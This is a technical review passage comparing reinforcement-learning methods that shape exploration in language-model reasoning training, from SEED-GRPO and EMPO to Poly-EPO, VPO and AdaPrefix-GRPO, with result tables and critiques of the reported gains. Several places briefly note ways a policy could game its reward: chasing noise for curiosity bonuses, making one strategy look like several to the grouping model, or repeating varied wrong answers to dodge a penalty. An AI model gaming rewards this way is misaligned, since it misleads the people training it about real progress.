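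| Answers in the group | Advantage of a correct attempt | SE ÷ ln 8 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight different answers, all wrong | No correct attempt; every advantage is 0 | 1.00 | 0.980 |
| Eight different answers, one correct | +0.875 | 1.00 | 0.980 |
| Seven identical wrong answers, one correct | +0.875 | 0.53 | 0.989 |
| Seven correct answers, one wrong | +0.125 | 0.53 | 0.989 |

In the first row, there is no update for the multiplier to scale. SEED-GRPO therefore cannot protect the policy from prompts it always fails or help it solve them. Learning from such a prompt first requires a successful attempt, which could come, for example, from sampling attempts that begin with different openings.

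The scaling affects only mixed groups, and it shrinks the update most when a single correct answer appears among scattered errors. For exploration, that correct answer is the attempt most worth reinforcing. The last two rows get the same multiplier, even though the majority is wrong in one and right in the other, because entropy does not depend on which cluster is correct.

A reader raised this objection in the online discussion, writing that correct answers to difficult questions seem "more deserving to learn". The researchers replied that they had started with the same idea and increased the advantages on uncertain prompts, but training soon collapsed. They suspect that a success on such a prompt is often an unreliable outlier. They gave no figures for these early trials, but they probably increased the advantages by much more than 2%, since an increase that small could hardly make training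 collapse.

Another reader pointed out that a model repeating one wrong answer would look confident. The researchers replied that wrong answers to truly hard problems usually vary widely. With a pass-or-fail reward, a group of identical wrong answers would produce no update anyway.

### Scores and ablations

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,500 problems from the harder levels of MATH (3 to 5). Their baseline was Dr. GRPO, which omits the same two divisions as SEED-GRPO, so the two methods should differ only in the multiplier.

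The five test sets were AIME 2024, AMC, MATH, Minerva and OlympiadBench. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper reports these results:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Training steps | AIME 2024 | MATH | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 8 | 400 | 43.3% | 80.0% | 51.4% |
| SEED-GRPO | 8 | 384 | 40.0% | 81.4% | not given |
| SEED-GRPO | 8 | 928 | 46.7% | 83.0% | 56.6% |
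| SEED-GRPO | 16 | 360 | 56.7% | 83.4% | 58.2% |

The paper credits semantic entropy with the 5.2-point gain from 51.4% to 56.6%, but the SEED-GRPO run that scored 56.6% lasted more than twice as long as the Dr. GRPO run. In runs of nearly equal length, SEED-GRPO scored lower on AIME and slightly higher on MATH. The run with 16 attempts per problem generated about 1.8 times as many attempts as the Dr. GRPO run, and the comparison includes no Dr. GRPO run with 16 attempts per problem.

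The 56.6% is also the best result rather than a typical one. Three runs with the default settings averaged 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, though the five separate means average 54.1%. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the three runs averaged 43.3%, the same as Dr. GRPO.

The results for different values of α also suggest that chance plays a large part. The average score was 52.7% at α = 0.01, 56.6% at 0.02 and 54.6% at 0.03. If f is 1 − x, these settings shrink an update by at most 1%, 2% and 3%. Raising that limit from 1% to 2% seems unlikely to add 3.9 points, but a difference of that size between two single runs would be unsurprising, since repeated runs vary by 2.0 points.

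For the smaller model, the average rose from 42.1% with Dr. GRPO to 43.5%. A third model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, reached 64.0%. The size of its gain is unknown because four of the six scores in its "before training" row are identical to those in the Dr. GRPO row, evidently because of a copying error.

The gains therefore more likely come from longer training, larger groups and selecting the best run than from the multiplier. Showing that the multiplier caused them would require repeated runs of both methods with the same group size and number of steps.

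### Rewarding agreement directly

Another research team proposed EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization) in 2025 as a way to train without reference answers. It uses semantic entropy as the training objective. Each attempt's reward is the estimated probability of its cluster, so the answer the policy already gives most often gets the highest reward.

In the group with clusters of five, two and one, EMPO's rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, with a mean of 0.47 over the eight attempts. The five majority attempts get an advantage of +0.16, the pair −0.22 and the single answer −0.34. If the pair is correct, EMPO makes the correct answer less likely. SEED-GRPO still gives the pair a positive advantage, because the verifier determines its sign.

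EMPO can work when the majority is usually right. On MATH problems, Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.73 between semantic entropy and the model's success rate, so its answers tended to agree on problems it could solve. On the harder OlympiadBench, the correlation was only −0.44. When the correct answer is rare, training on agreement cannot find it and tends to eliminate it.

SEED-GRPO shrinks updates on uncertain prompts. If those are mostly hard prompts, this shifts training toward problems the policy already solves. The shift is negligible when updates shrink by only 2%, but stronger scaling would harm exploration.

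### Two gaps in entropy, and GCPO

Zhang and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a poor guide to how large an update should be. Their standard of comparison is gradient variance, which measures how much the attempts in a group disagree about the direction in which to change the parameters. They split the variance of the underlying gradients, before the advantages weight them, into two parts:

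total variance = average variance within clusters + variance between cluster averages

Semantic entropy depends only on the clusters' probabilities, so it does not measure the variance within clusters or the distance between them. An attempt that makes an error in its last line and one that misreads the whole problem each form a separate cluster and add equally to the entropy, though they may need very different corrections. Zhang and colleagues call this the anisotropic gap, because entropy treats disagreement as equally severe in every direction.

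Their second objection, the calibration gap, is that entropy ignores reward. A group of eight different wrong answers has the same entropy as a group of seven different wrong answers and a correct one, but the model can learn only from the second group. Suppressing uncertain prompts can therefore remove some of the most informative groups. This objection applies fully to strong scaling but hardly at all to a 2% cut.

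Their replacement, Geometric-aware Calibrated Policy Optimization (GCPO), uses two multipliers. One shrinks the update when the answers are far apart in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have vectors close together. GCPO has two versions of the distance measure. Cosine dispersion averages the distance between every pair of answers. Barycentric transport groups the answers into clusters and measures how far each cluster lies from a common center, giving larger clusters more weight.

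The other multiplier enlarges the update when the rewards in the group differ. It is 1 + α_G × RD, where RD is the total distance of the rewards from their mean, divided by the largest total possible. The strength α_G is 0.6 ÷ ln G by default, which is about 0.22 for groups of 16. An evenly split group of 16 gets a multiplier of 1.22, and a group with one success in 16 gets 1.05. GCPO's scaling therefore depends more on reward than SEED-GRPO's does, but it still gives more weight to problems that the policy solves about half the time than to those it has barely begun to solve.

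Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three question-answering datasets: NarrativeQA (books and film scripts), Qasper (scientific papers) and HotpotQA (facts spread over several documents). The reward depends on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so answers can earn partial credit, and a correct answer in different words can score poorly.

| Method | NarrativeQA, accuracy | Qasper, accuracy | HotpotQA, exact match |
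|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.2% | 11.6% | 37.1% |
| GRPO with semantic entropy | 71.8% | 13.3% | 44.2% |
| EMPO | 57.4% | 12.0% | not available |
| GCPO, cosine dispersion | 72.6% | 13.7% | 46.8% |
| GCPO, barycentric transport | 73.8% | 13.9% | 47.3% |

GCPO did best, but semantic entropy alone achieved about 70% of GCPO's gain over GRPO on each dataset. This is a better result for entropy scaling than any in the SEED-GRPO experiments, and it seems at odds with the title *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*. Stronger scaling may explain the better result. If the entropy baseline used the same default setting as GCPO, its scaling was roughly ten times as strong as SEED-GRPO's.

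The advantage was less clear in math, where answers are either right or wrong. GCPO with cosine dispersion scored 74.7% on MATH500 and 38.2% on OlympiadBench, against 68.5% and 36.3% for the entropy baseline. The small SEED-GRPO model's published scores were higher on both, at 75.4% and 41.3%, though the training setups differed. The comparison did not include plain GRPO, so it does not show whether any of these multipliers improved on it.

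Distance in meaning was also less consistently correlated with gradient variance in math. Barycentric transport had a rank correlation with gradient variance of 0.61 on MATH but 0.15 on OlympiadBench, and semantic entropy had 0.41 and 0.17. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because two valid solutions may look very different, while a correct and an incorrect one may differ by only a single wrong step.

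## Rewarding variety among sampled answers

Unlike SEED-GRPO, several methods encourage variety directly. They loosen the limit on rare tokens, give a bonus to unfamiliar attempts, score several attempts together, or keep the parts of a reward separate so that different attempts can excel at different things.

All methods that reward variety face the problem that most unusual attempts are wrong. If only attempts that pass the verifier can earn the bonus, a group in which every attempt fails still produces no update. If wrong attempts can earn it too, such a group does produce an update, but the update may reinforce errors.

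### A looser limit for rare tokens

Standard clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by 20% since the policy sampled it. DAPO's Clip-Higher uses separate limits for increases and decreases:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

DAPO keeps ε_low at 0.2 and raises ε_high to 0.28, so a token with probability 0.001 is reinforced until it reaches 0.00128 instead of 0.0012. If every batch raised the token exactly to the limit, its probability would reach 0.5 after 26 batches instead of 35. Loosening the lower limit as well would let failed attempts push their tokens toward zero faster.

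Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, measured the effect of Clip-Higher on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO. After 2,000 steps, token entropy was 0.34 with Clip-Higher and had fallen to 0.03 without it.

The upper limit affects only tokens with a positive advantage. With a pass-or-fail reward, those tokens come from attempts that the verifier accepted, so Clip-Higher does not reward errors. It also cannot reinforce a correct attempt that the policy never samples.

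Higher entropy did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve either. The share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.7% before training to 46.7% after GRPO with Clip-Higher.

### Adding entropy to the advantage

Cheng and colleagues went further and gave extra weight to uncertain tokens. They had noticed that entropy was higher at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", in sentences where the model checks its own work, and in sentences unlike anything the base model had written.

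Their method adds a term to each token's advantage. In the released code, the term is

min(α × H, |A| ÷ κ)

where H is the token entropy, α is 0.4 for GRPO and κ is 2. (The equation in the paper also divides α by κ, which only changes the scale.) Suppose two of eight attempts pass, so that passes have an advantage of +1.73 and failures −0.58. At a token with entropy 1, the advantage of a pass rises to +2.13 and that of a failure to −0.29. At a token with entropy 0.05, both change by only 0.02.

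The added term is never more than half the size of the original advantage, so it cannot make a failed attempt's advantage positive. The verifier's result still determines which attempts are reinforced. When every attempt in a group fails, the original advantages are zero, so the added term is also zero.

The method also differs from a standard entropy bonus, or regularizer, which adds entropy to the training objective and pushes the policy toward more even probabilities. Cheng and colleagues compared the two, using Clip-Higher in every trained version:

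| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2% | 66.7% | 2.2% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 11.9% | 46.7% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with entropy regularizer | 16.0% | 50.0% | 9.3% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with entropy term in the advantage | 12.6% | 56.7% | 11.8% | 53.3% |

Each exam has 30 problems, so the term added three solved problems at k = 256 on one year's exam and one on the other's. It recovered only half of what GRPO had lost on AIME 2024. With a Qwen2.5 model specialized in math, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 30.9% to 33.7%, but pass@256 fell from 83.3% to 80.0%.

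Despite its name, the method lowered entropy, to 0.17 after 2,000 steps compared with 0.34 for GRPO alone, because it reinforces successful choices most strongly where the policy was uncertain, which reduces that uncertainty. The regularizer raised entropy, but entropy spiked after step 1,500 and training became unstable. The model trained with the entropy term also wrote longer responses, so some of its gains may come from using more computation per attempt.

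An outside comparison in *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) found smaller effects. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 37.3% for GRPO and 38.1% with the entropy term. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 32.8%, but pass@16 fell from 51.3% to 50.9%. On HumanEval+, pass@16 rose from 93.3% to 95.1%.

Li and Li compared these methods with their own, which is designed to stop successful approaches from crowding each other out. It sets the target probability of each attempt by multiplying the old probability by e^(A/η), where A is the attempt's advantage and η is a constant, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two approaches with the same advantage are multiplied by the same number, so one that starts out six times as common as the other stays six times as common. Under the basic policy-gradient update, that ratio grew from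 six to 24 in ten steps. Their method averaged 40.1% on the math benchmarks and reached a pass@16 of 52.0% on LiveCodeBench and 95.7% on HumanEval+.

### Why random rewards can raise scores

Two odd results cast doubt on entropy as a measure of exploration. Several research teams have improved math scores without a verifier by training a model only to lower its entropy, which discourages exploration. Others have improved them by rewarding attempts at random, which gives the policy no useful signal to exploit.

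One proposed explanation for the effect of random rewards was clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so common tokens can gain more than rare ones. Even random rewards might therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, including giving answers memorized from a leaked benchmark.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested whether clipping explains the accuracy gains from random rewards by giving each attempt a reward of 0 or 1 by coin flip. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on groups of 16 attempts, with and without clipping, and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, so clipping is unlikely to be the source of the gains. Clipping also never affected more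 than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues explain the rise using a policy with only two options. Small random updates lower this policy's entropy on average unless one option has a probability above about 82%, in which case they tend to make the probabilities more even, which raises entropy. Accuracy could improve while entropy was rising, so falling entropy cannot explain why random rewards work.

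As with EMPO, lowering entropy helps only when the policy's most probable answers are usually right. This would explain why the results depend on how hard the problems are for the model. When Chen and colleagues switched to past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress with random rewards, while two stronger models improved in the early epochs.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theory of why stronger models benefit from random rewards. If n of G attempts are correct and the rewards are accurate, the advantages of the correct attempts add up to n(1 − n/G) before any division by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, this is 4 when eight attempts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards destroy this signal, and they argue that stronger models suffer less because their signal is smaller.

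The theory explains why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less but not why it rises. With coin-flip rewards, the advantages of the correct attempts add up to zero on average, for any n. The rewards therefore don't favor correct attempts over wrong ones on average, so something else must cause the gain.

Memorization remains a possible cause. Chen and colleagues reject it for two reasons. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same benchmark, did not improve as much, which shows that memorization isn't enough by itself. A distilled Llama model also improved, but this is weaker evidence because they also report signs of contamination in its base and teacher models. Another team found no consistent gains from random rewards, but it used shorter responses, different training data and a lower learning rate.

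A higher pass@1 on a familiar benchmark or a change in entropy is therefore weak evidence of exploration. Success on problems that the policy rarely solved before, or a higher pass@k at large k, is better evidence.

### Paying for unfamiliar answers

Reinforcement learning for games has long used bonuses for novelty. Curiosity methods train a second network to make predictions about what the agent encounters, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error:

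bonus = ‖prediction − observation‖²

Familiar situations are easy to predict, so they earn only a small bonus. A known weakness is that pure noise is also hard to predict, so an agent can collect the bonus by seeking out randomness. For a language model, the equivalent would be producing incoherent text. At least one project has applied random network distillation, a curiosity method, to language models, but the extra network makes such methods harder to scale.

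Counting is a simpler method when there are few enough things to count. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) counts final answers. A math problem has countless possible written solutions, but the paper's base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even after many samples.

They also found that training reduces variety on problems the policy has never solved. Those problems produce no updates under a pass-or-fail reward, so the loss of variety must carry over from problems it has solved.

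Their first bonus for answer a to problem x is

b(x, a) = min(1, 1 ÷ √N(x, a))

where N is the number of times the policy has given that answer. A constant c sets the weight of the bonus, which is added to the advantage. To keep the policy from earning it by attaching a strange answer to ordinary reasoning, Song and colleagues exclude the tokens of the final answer from the update.

With this bonus, the policy solved more of its training problems, but its test scores did not improve consistently, probably because the verifier is deterministic. Once the verifier has rejected the answer 15, that answer will always be wrong, yet the policy still receives a bonus of 0.71 for a second visit and 0.5 for a fourth.

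A better version subtracts a constant, for example 0.5:

| Times the policy has given the answer | Bonus | Bonus minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

This version discourages repeated errors, and it can do so even when every attempt in the group fails, a case where ordinary GRPO has no effect. It would also penalize a correct answer that the policy gives often, so Song and colleagues switch off the bonus when every attempt in the group is correct. In mixed groups, c must be small enough for the verifier's reward to outweigh the penalty.

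They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B with three random seeds each and tested them on competition math. In most settings, this version had a higher pass@k than GRPO at every k from 1 to 32. One exception was the Qwen model after 100 steps, which had a lower pass@1 but a much higher pass@32.

The count covers the whole of training, so it does not guarantee variety at any one time. A policy could give one rare answer in all its attempts, then move on to another. Song and colleagues also tried a penalty for repetition within the current group:

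b = −(number of other attempts with the same answer) ÷ (group size)

If eight attempts answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 40 once, the penalties are −0.5, −0.125 and 0. The penalty raised the number of different answers per group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems, but the number stayed at 2.3 on solved ones. Final pass@k at large k was better than with the historical count, but the policy solved fewer problems during training. The policy could also avoid the penalty by giving the same eight different wrong answers every time.

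Counting answers also works only if what the model learns from one line of reasoning carries over to others with the same answer. Song and colleagues prove that without this, the search can take as long as trying every line of reasoning one by one, however few answers there are. The method does not suit programs or proofs, which have no short final answer to count.

### Measuring novelty inside the model

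Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare attempts by the model's internal activity instead. As a language model processes a token, it computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Averaging the hidden states over an attempt gives a vector h that summarizes it. The novelty bonus is

b = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over the group

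Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus lies between 0 and 1, and it is large when h points in a direction that few other attempts share. Suppose λ = 0.1, seven attempts have the same vector, an eighth has a vector at right angles to it, and both vectors have length 1. The seven each get a bonus of 1 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 0.14, and the eighth gets 1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.91.

Tuyls and colleagues first used the bonus without any training, to choose which sampled attempts to send to the verifier. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this selection cut the average number of checks needed to find a correct answer by about half on two math sets, a coding set and a number puzzle. The model still has to generate all the attempts, so the method reduces only the verification work.

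The weakest models gained nothing from the method or did worse than with random selection, probably because their hidden states are less informative. The method also failed at high temperature, where incoherent responses may look novel.

The training reward is the verifier's reward plus the bonus multiplied by a constant β. On AIME 2024, the resulting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model needed 80 attempts per problem to match the GRPO model's score with 256. Across three math benchmarks, it matched GRPO's pass@256 with between a third and a thirteenth of the attempts. With few attempts per problem, it sometimes did slightly worse than the GRPO model.

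They also compared the novelty bonus with a method that gives extra reward only to correct attempts the policy was unlikely to write. On AIME 2024, that method did slightly better up to k = 64, and the novelty bonus did better at larger k.

Wrong attempts also receive the novelty bonus, and GRPO can magnify it. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ only by the bonus, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels β, however small it is. If all eight attempts fail in the example with seven similar ones, the unusual attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct attempt in a group of eight would get under ordinary GRPO.

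When all eight attempts are correct, ordinary GRPO makes no update, but the same calculation with the novelty bonus reinforces the rare method. This could help stop one correct method from crowding out another.

### Scoring attempts as a set

Pass@k can also be the training objective. The algorithm samples N attempts, forms every possible set of k, and scores a set 1 if it contains at least one correct attempt. An attempt's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

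Eight attempts, two of them correct, form 70 sets of four with an average score of 0.79. Every set that contains a given correct attempt scores 1, so that attempt's advantage is +0.21. The sets that contain a given wrong attempt average 0.71, so that attempt's advantage is −0.07. Ordinary training without division by the standard deviation gives correct attempts an advantage of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25.

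Orney and colleagues derive the expected values for a policy with pass rate p. A correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − p)ⁿ, and a wrong one has −p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose again that an update can change only the log-odds of passing. The average push from ordinary training is p(1 − p), and from the set objective it is p(1 − p)ⁿ, apart from a constant factor. For n = 8:

| Pass rate p | Advantage of a correct attempt, ordinary | Advantage of a correct attempt, pass@8 | Average push, ordinary | Average push, pass@8 |
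|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.0099 | 0.0092 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

Under ordinary training, a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 influences the policy update 25 times as strongly as one with a pass rate of 0.01. Under pass@8 training, the harder problem has almost five times as much influence as the easier one. This shift occurs almost entirely because pass@8 training gives very little weight to the easier problem, on which eight attempts would nearly always include a success.

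Rewarding a set of answers for containing at least one success reduces reliability on a single attempt, because a policy that already passes half the time gains little reward by passing more often. A group in which every answer fails still produces no update, since every set drawn from it scores 0. The objective also gives a successful set the same reward whether its answers use different methods or the same one.

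*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested max@k, a graded version of this objective that rewards the best score in a set instead of a single pass. On a maze task, max@k raised the average best score from 0.43 to 0.53 with three attempts, and from 0.43 to 0.58 with 30. It made almost no difference on a task of chained questions.

### Rewarding sets that are both correct and varied

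Poly-EPO, the method that Orney and colleagues introduced in April 2026, does ask for different methods. It scores a set of n attempts as

(share of attempts that are correct) × (number of different strategies ÷ n)

A second language model is instructed to group the attempts by strategy and ignore differences in wording. The score multiplies variety by correctness, so a varied set scores 0 unless the verifier accepts at least one attempt.

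A wrong attempt can still be rewarded when it is scored together with correct ones. Suppose three of four attempts use the same method and are correct, and the fourth tries a new method and fails. With sets of three, the set without the new method scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, and the other three each score 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. The average is 0.417, so the failed attempt has an advantage of +0.028 and each correct one has −0.009. Training would make the wrong attempt more likely and the correct ones slightly less likely.

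Orney and colleagues intend this effect, which they call optimistic exploration. It makes more sense for strategies than for final answers, because a rejected answer will never be right, but a promising method may work once the model fixes a mistake in carrying it out. If the method cannot work, however, the reward is wasted.

An ordinary novelty bonus reinforces fewer wrong attempts on problems the policy often solves. If the reward is correctness plus λ times novelty, a wrong attempt is reinforced only if its novelty exceeds the average by at least p ÷ λ, where p is the problem's pass rate. With λ = 0.5, that margin is 0.1 when the pass rate is 0.05, and no wrong attempt can be reinforced when the pass rate is above 0.5, because novelty is at most 1. Orney and colleagues see this as a defect, though it may be sensible to explore less on problems that are already mostly solved.

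They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 math problems, with eight attempts at each, and compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with GRPO plus an ordinary variety bonus. Poly-EPO had the highest pass@k at larger k, with gains of up to 20%. Both alternatives scored below the original Qwen3-4B-Base from as early as k = 32. With majority voting, Poly-EPO was at least as accurate as the alternatives, although its votes were more spread out.

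During training, the number of different strategies among correct attempts rose with Poly-EPO, stayed roughly constant with the ordinary bonus and eventually fell with GRPO. This measurement is partly circular, because the model that counted the strategies also supplied the reward for them, but the pass@k results don't have this problem. Poly-EPO's attempts also diverged earlier in the text, which matters because most of the variety lost in the Countdown experiments was in how solutions began.

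The grouping is the method's weak point. The second model groups answers without fixed rules, so a policy might learn to make one strategy look like several.

### Keeping the parts of a reward separate

Training can use a test suite to reward variety without a second model, because programs that pass different tests behave differently. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi et al., May 2026) keeps the result of each test, or of any other part of the reward, as a separate number in a vector r.

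The policy writes several answers in one response, three in these experiments, so it can see its earlier answers while writing the next. The algorithm then draws random weights w that add up to 1 and finds the answer with the highest weighted score. The reward for the whole set S is the average over many such draws:

R(S) = average over w of max over y in S of (w · r(y))

Suppose there are two tests, and the policy writes two programs that each pass one of them. If both pass the same test, the set scores 0.5 on average. If they pass different tests, one of them always passes the test with the greater weight, so the set scores 0.75 on average. An ordinary average over tests gives each program 0.5 in either case. If a program passes both tests, the set scores 1 and the partly correct programs add nothing.

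Answers differ under this reward only if the verifier's separate verdicts on them differ. Two programs that pass the same tests are equivalent, even if one uses a better algorithm. Like other methods that give partial credit, VPO can learn from a group in which no attempt is fully correct.

The table shows the average best score among 3 and among 30 answers. Scores combine the parts of the reward with the same fixed weights that GRPO used in training. MuSiQue contains questions whose answers depend on several paragraphs, EUREQA requires the model to identify five linked entities, ToolRL tests function calls, and in Maze the model must collect items and avoid lava on the way to an exit.

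| Task | Untrained, 3 / 30 | GRPO, 3 / 30 | Max@k, 3 / 30 | VPO, 3 / 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.310 / 0.423 | 0.711 / 0.728 | 0.757 / 0.802 | 0.742 / 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 0.081 / 0.153 | 0.212 / 0.236 | 0.206 / 0.237 | 0.213 / 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.112 / 0.123 | 0.921 / 0.925 | 0.940 / 0.954 | 0.897 / 0.952 |
| Maze | 0.341 / 0.714 | 0.432 / 0.432 | 0.526 / 0.577 | 0.512 / 0.593 |

With 30 answers, VPO beat GRPO on all four tasks and max@k on three of them. With three answers, it trailed max@k on three tasks and GRPO on one. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO had the higher pass@1, but VPO overtook it as k grew.

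VPO's gain depended on combining random weights with several answers per response. On MuSiQue, random weights with one answer per response scored 0.728, the same as GRPO with 30 answers, while fixed weights with several answers scored only 0.633. More sampling did not explain the gain either, since GRPO with three times as many rollouts reached 0.763 on the best of three answers, compared with 0.779 for VPO in the same set of runs.

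On Maze, the untrained model beat every trained one at 30 attempts. GRPO scored the same with 30 attempts as with 3, so its answers had become nearly identical. VPO kept its answers varied but still missed some routes that the untrained model found by chance.

VPO also needs a reward whose parts can conflict. When it was trained on chatbot answers with five quality scores, the scores nearly always rose and fell together, and VPO did no better than ordinary training. If the verifier returns only one pass-or-fail verdict, the reward vector has a single entry and VPO becomes a form of pass@k training.

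## Changing where an attempt starts

A reward for variety takes effect only after the policy has written its attempts. Other methods change how the attempts begin. The policy can continue a partial solution or follow a hint or a learned prefix, or its attempts can be grouped with attempts from another model.

### Why the opening matters

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of finding every number base b above 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. An attempt that starts by rewriting the two numbers as b + 7 and 9b + 7 is almost finished. Since 9(b + 7) − (9b + 7) = 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49. An attempt that starts by expanding the numerals wrongly may conclude that no such base exists, and changing the wording of later steps will not correct the error.

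Raising the temperature adds randomness at every token. Most tokens only continue an approach the policy has already chosen, so the extra randomness often just changes the wording. Sometimes it causes an error, and the risk grows with the length of the solution. If a higher temperature adds a 1% chance at each token of an error that ruins the solution, only 0.7% of 500-token solutions avoid one. Changing the opening requires only one departure from what the policy would usually write, and the policy can then generate the rest as usual.

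Temperature also never changes which token is the most probable. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tested a schedule that started at a temperature of 2.0 and cooled steadily to 1.0. With 16 attempts, the model solved 73.6% of MATH-500 problems on this schedule and 82.4% at a constant 1.8, even though the schedule was below 1.8 after about the first 110 tokens. The hot start had apparently ruined many solutions before the temperature fell. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), randomly varying how a symbolic task was presented broadened three models' solutions by 27 to 34 points more than a higher temperature did.

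In the Countdown experiments, solutions lost variety mostly in how they began. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) finds that the first token alone affects variety. Forcing the policy to start with its 20th most likely token gave more varied continuations than ordinary sampling, and on one problem such a token still led to the correct answer. During training, GRPO makes the most likely first token more likely, although that token has little to do with whether the answer is right.

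### Supplying part of a solution

The most direct way to improve an opening is to write it for the policy. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, July 2026) introduced AdaPrefix-GRPO, which gives the policy the first part of a reference solution, lets it write the rest, and checks the final answer. Supplying more of the solution generally makes the problem easier, so the length of the supplied part controls the success rate.

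The method aims for a success rate of one half. When a fraction p of G attempts pass, the advantages of the passes add up to G × p(1 − p) before any division by the standard deviation. This total is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals G/4. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the total to G√(p(1 − p)), which also peaks at p = 0.5.

This calculation finds the strongest signal for finishing a partly solved problem. It does not prove that the same rate is best for learning to solve the whole problem, so Beliaev also tested other targets. The accuracies below are for new problems with nothing supplied:

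| Target success rate | p(1 − p) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.109 | 41.9% |
| 25% | 0.188 | 44.7% |
| 37.5% | 0.234 | 46.5% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 48.2% |
| 62.5% | 0.234 | 46.7% |
| 75% | 0.188 | 45.1% |
| 87.5% | 0.109 | 43.8% |

The order matches the theory, but each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so anything from 37.5% to 62.5% may work equally well.

As the policy improves, it needs less help. Every ten training steps, the software compares the recent success rate with the target and adjusts the supplied fraction:

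new fraction = current fraction + (0.5 − success rate) × (last change in fraction ÷ last change in success rate)

Suppose the fraction has just gone from 0.50 to 0.46 and the success rate from 62% to 58%. The formula gives 0.38, but the software limits each change to 0.05, so the next fraction is 0.41. Harder problems get somewhat more than this shared fraction and easier ones less. Over the last fifth of training, an upper limit on the supplied part falls to zero.

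The software also masks the supplied tokens, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. They remain in the policy's context, but training reinforces only the tokens the policy generated.

Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on hard math problems and tested it on 1,000 others of the same difficulty, again with nothing supplied. Accuracy was 22.8% before training, 30.1% after GRPO and 48.2% after AdaPrefix-GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 32.8%, 35.1% and 56.3%. A method that never adjusted its initial choice of supplied lengths reached only 36.2%, so most of the gain came from adjusting them.

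The two trained models used the same training compute, apart from the attempts that AdaPrefix-GRPO needs for calibration. Those attempts would add less than a fifth to the compute, according to Beliaev's formula.

Beliaev reports that the trained model solved about 22% of the problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, which doesn't fit the other results. Even if the trained model also solved every other problem, its total would be 32.8% + 0.22 × 67.2% = 47.6%, well short of the reported 56.3%. The 22% may refer to a different set of problems, but Beliaev has not released the code or detailed training data that could settle this.

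### How much help to give

A policy trained with hints can come to depend on them. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that success with a hint transfers better to the original problem, without the hint, when it relies less on the hint. *ADHint* (2025) got its best results when its hints supplied at most 20% of a solution. Longer hints made success too easy and biased the updates.

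AI companies also use partial solutions in training. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), Baidu added the start of a reasoning trace to hard problems and shortened it as training went on. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) says that, without hints, the model failed all four attempts on 25.6% of about 8,000 training problems. Training with partial solutions raised its average on the OpenCompass benchmarks from 79.4 to 80.1, a much smaller improvement than Beliaev's.

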